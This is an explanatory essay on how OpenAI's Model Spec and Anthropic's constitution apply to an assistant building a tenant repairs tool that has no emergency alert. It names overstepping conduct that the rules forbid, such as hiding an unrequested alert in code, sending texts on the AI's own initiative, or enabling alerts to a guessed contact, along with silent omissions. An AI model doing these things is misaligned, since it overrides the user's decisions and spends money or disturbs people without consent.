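OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the company expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects. The 2025 edition of the Model Spec explains that confirming every step of a long task would often be impractical, and that people who have to approve trivial steps may get into the habit of approving everything.

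The March article also points out that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the model. OpenAI gives this as a reason for writing specific policies instead of leaving the model to work everything out from broad goals. The housing association's hotline is one such safeguard. Because the assistant doesn't know what safeguards exist, it has reason not to assume either that the tool needs its own alerts or that somebody else has emergencies covered.

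For longer tasks, OpenAI tells its models to work within an agreed scope, which sets what the agent may pursue, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. A product's design can set the scope, or the agent can propose one. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the agent to arrange a business trip to London. The agent lists the flights, hotel nights and transfers it intends to book, proposes a $4,000 limit and a 24-hour deadline, and asks for corrections before booking anything.

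A similar message about the repairs tool might read: "I'll build a form and a queue that shows the oldest report first. It won't alert anyone to emergencies. Is that right, or should I add something?" The assistant then interrupts the user only once to check both the order and the alert.

The agent has to stay within the agreed scope even when going outside it seems to be in the user's interest. If a broader scope would substantially improve the result, the agent should tell the user and ask for approval. This is probably the clearest rule against adding a text-message service the user didn't request, and it also counts against staying silent when one is needed. The rule is less clear when nobody has discussed scope, which is usually the case when a request is only two sentences long.

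### Side effects

OpenAI's Model Spec defines a side effect as a change an agent makes beyond its objective. Examples include spending money, sending emails and deleting files. The agent should keep such effects small, prefer actions that are easy to reverse, and avoid disrupting the user and other people.

For the repairs tool, the rule separates actions that might otherwise look alike:

- Writing alert code that stays switched off affects nobody, and the employee can delete it.
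- Opening an account with a text-message company spends the association's money.
- Sending a test alert to the office manager at midnight disturbs someone who isn't part of the conversation.

The rule is harder to apply to what the finished tool does three weeks later. Most of OpenAI's examples involve the agent's own actions, whereas the harm to the tenant comes from a queue that the employee put into use. The newest edition may cover this better. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. If the assistant thinks of gas reports, it can easily foresee one getting stuck behind 140 other jobs.

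Until October 2026, controlling side effects was a root-level rule. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs. An employee can therefore set it aside, but only explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he mentions an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

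A related rule, still at root level, requires the model to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. For example, an assistant that finds a tenant called "Test Tenant" shouldn't conclude that the on-call number is fake.

### What the assistant must tell the employee

By default, OpenAI forbids the model from misleading people, including by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. The model should also volunteer anything about its actions that a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential. An employee would surely be surprised to learn that a gas leak reported through the new form can go unaddressed until Thursday.

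If the assistant has noticed the problem but builds exactly what was requested without mentioning it, it breaks the honesty rule. The rule is at user level, so "keep it simple" doesn't waive it, though "Don't tell me about limitations" might.

The honesty rule doesn't cover an assistant that never thought of emergencies, but OpenAI also tells the model to look past the literal wording and consider the plausible goals of everyone involved, including third parties. The tenants are third parties here, so an assistant that reads "tenants" and "repairs" in the request without considering what tenants might report has interpreted it poorly.

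The assistant can consider tenants' interests, but it shouldn't act on their behalf. In OpenAI's example of a user having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest ways to approach the colleague but must never message them on its own initiative. It also shouldn't take it upon itself to enforce laws. It can tell the employee about the 24-hour limit in Awaab's Law, but it shouldn't hide an alert in the code to make the landlord comply.

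In a passage from the October 2026 edition that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI argues that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases its users didn't anticipate. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own, "risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to an overlooked consequence, and to mention that consequence when appropriate. The model's prediction of what the user would eventually decide doesn't count as the user's decision.

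So an assistant that is 95% sure the employee would want an alert should still mention it and let the employee choose. This works well in a live conversation but less well overnight, when the employee can't reply and the assistant has to deliver something. The overnight build is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

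### Rules written for code

The Model Spec also has a user-level rule against overstepping, which OpenAI illustrates with a coding example. A user asks the model to add type labels to a function that finds the smallest number in a list. These labels state what kind of data each variable holds. The function has a bug. It starts from zero, so it returns zero if every number in the list is positive.

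In a chat, the model should add the type labels and point out the bug without fixing it. This resembles delivering the plain queue with a warning about gas. The comparison is imperfect because anything beyond type labels is clearly extra, while a new tool has no existing text to show where the job ends.

In a second version of the example, a developer wants only the modified code. The model should add the labels and leave the bug in place without mentioning it, because software will probably use the answer directly and an explanatory sentence could break it.

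This could matter a great deal to the housing employee, who may be using a website builder that runs on one of OpenAI's models. If the builder's company told the model to return only code, the model has nowhere to put its warning except in the code. In a translation example, the model records an assumption as a code comment, which an employee who can't read code would never see.

The same company could fix this by giving the model a way to ask. OpenAI describes a coding app in which the model can reply only by calling functions. It calls one function to ask the user a clarifying question and another to deliver an answer. Whether the employee hears about the gas problem may depend as much on the product having a function for asking questions as on the model.

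A visible plan gives the user another chance to object. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT has been able since March 2026 to show a plan at the start of a response with GPT-5.4 Thinking, so that users can redirect it while it works. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has a built-in tool for asking the user questions and a planning mode in which it reads the project and proposes a plan, but doesn't edit files until the user approves. But a plan that lists "form, database, queue" won't help with gas reports unless it also includes how the software will handle urgent ones.

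Anthropic's prompting advice for its Claude 4 models includes a sample instruction for people whose assistant builds too much. It limits the model to changes that the user requested or that are clearly necessary, and rules out extra features. Using it to stop the assistant from adding dashboards may also discourage it from adding a gas notice. The instruction would still allow the notice, but only if the assistant judged it clearly necessary.

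### Anthropic's constitution

The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 relies more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action.

Anthropic asks Claude to consider a person's immediate request, their final goals, and the unstated standards they would expect a response to meet. Claude should read the request neither too literally nor too liberally. Anthropic's example of a final goal in coding is that the whole program should work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing one, though it needn't fix them.

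If the housing association has no hotline, an assistant that delivers a plain queue without comment is interpreting the request too literally. Building a contractor-booking system would be too liberal an interpretation. The gas alert could be a background standard or an overreach, depending on whether the association has a hotline.

Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. Claude can voice concerns about an instruction and then follow it. The layout of the form is clearly an employee's decision to make, but it is less clear that one employee has the right to leave tenants without any emergency cover.

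Anthropic wants Claude to take special responsibility for not harming third parties, and puts many limits on stepping in to prevent harms that nobody asked it to address. The repairs tool could involve either kind of harm. Adding an alert could count as stepping in, because the gas leak exists whatever the assistant does. But the assistant also built the queue that delays the report, and a tenant who would have phoned may now use the form. If the delay is seen as harm the assistant helped cause, warning the employee is part of taking responsibility for its own work.

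Anthropic recommends that its models avoid idle waiting on long tasks, for example by asking a question and continuing with other work, or by making their choices clear and reversible. OpenAI gives nearly identical advice, telling its models to ask and proceed at the same time.

### What the rules settle

The table applies both companies' texts to the things an assistant might do with the housing request.

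| Possible step | What the texts support | How clear they are |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a queue order | Choose one and report it | Clear about reporting, silent on which order |
| Say that the tool alerts nobody | Say so | Clear once the assistant has noticed |
| Ask about the hotline before building | Ask if a wrong guess would be costly | Left to judgement |
| Put the gas helpline number on the form | Either add it and say so, or suggest it | Left to judgement |
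| Switch on alerts to a guessed contact | Get confirmation first | Fairly clear |
| Hide an alert after the employee declined it | Don't | Clear |

The general advice to consider a request's purpose and the coding advice to show restraint conflict less than they seem to, because most of the restraint concerns what the assistant builds. If there is someone to tell, an assistant can follow both by building only what was requested and pointing out requirements that may be missing.

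The coding advice and the general advice do differ on the helpline notice. Under a strict reading of the coding advice, the model should leave the notice out and suggest it in the closing message, because nobody requested it. The general advice favors including it, since OpenAI lets a model take safe, conservative steps when it is unsure, and a line of text is easy to delete. The choice makes little difference if the employee reads the closing message, because adding or deleting the notice takes about a minute. If the employee doesn't read it, the tenant will see the helpline number only if the model included the notice.

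Personalisation could settle some cases. Infobae describes an example from the new Model Spec in which the model helps someone compare job offers. It can use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it. Similarly, an assistant that remembered the employee mentioning a hotline last month could write, "I've assumed emergencies still go through your hotline."

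### Published rules and actual behaviour

These documents describe what the companies want, which isn't always what their models do. OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec to be up to three months ahead of its models. Training can lag behind the text, contradict it, or miss unusual situations, and a model can learn the right answers for the wrong reasons. When the October 2026 edition came out, OpenAI again said its current models didn't fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

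In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios that test whether its models follow the Model Spec. Its newer models complied better than older ones, though OpenAI attributes a small part of the improvement to judging old models by recent policies. OpenAI designed the set to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each, so a good score would be weak evidence of how a model handles any single situation, such as a repairs form with no alert.

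Independent tests suggest that models don't yet fully follow the advice on asking questions. Months after OpenAI published its guideline, GPT-5.5 still missed almost half of the gaps in the *HiL-Bench* programming tasks. The guideline lets a model guess when a mistake would do little harm, but a model following it would usually ask in that benchmark, because guesses there nearly always fail.
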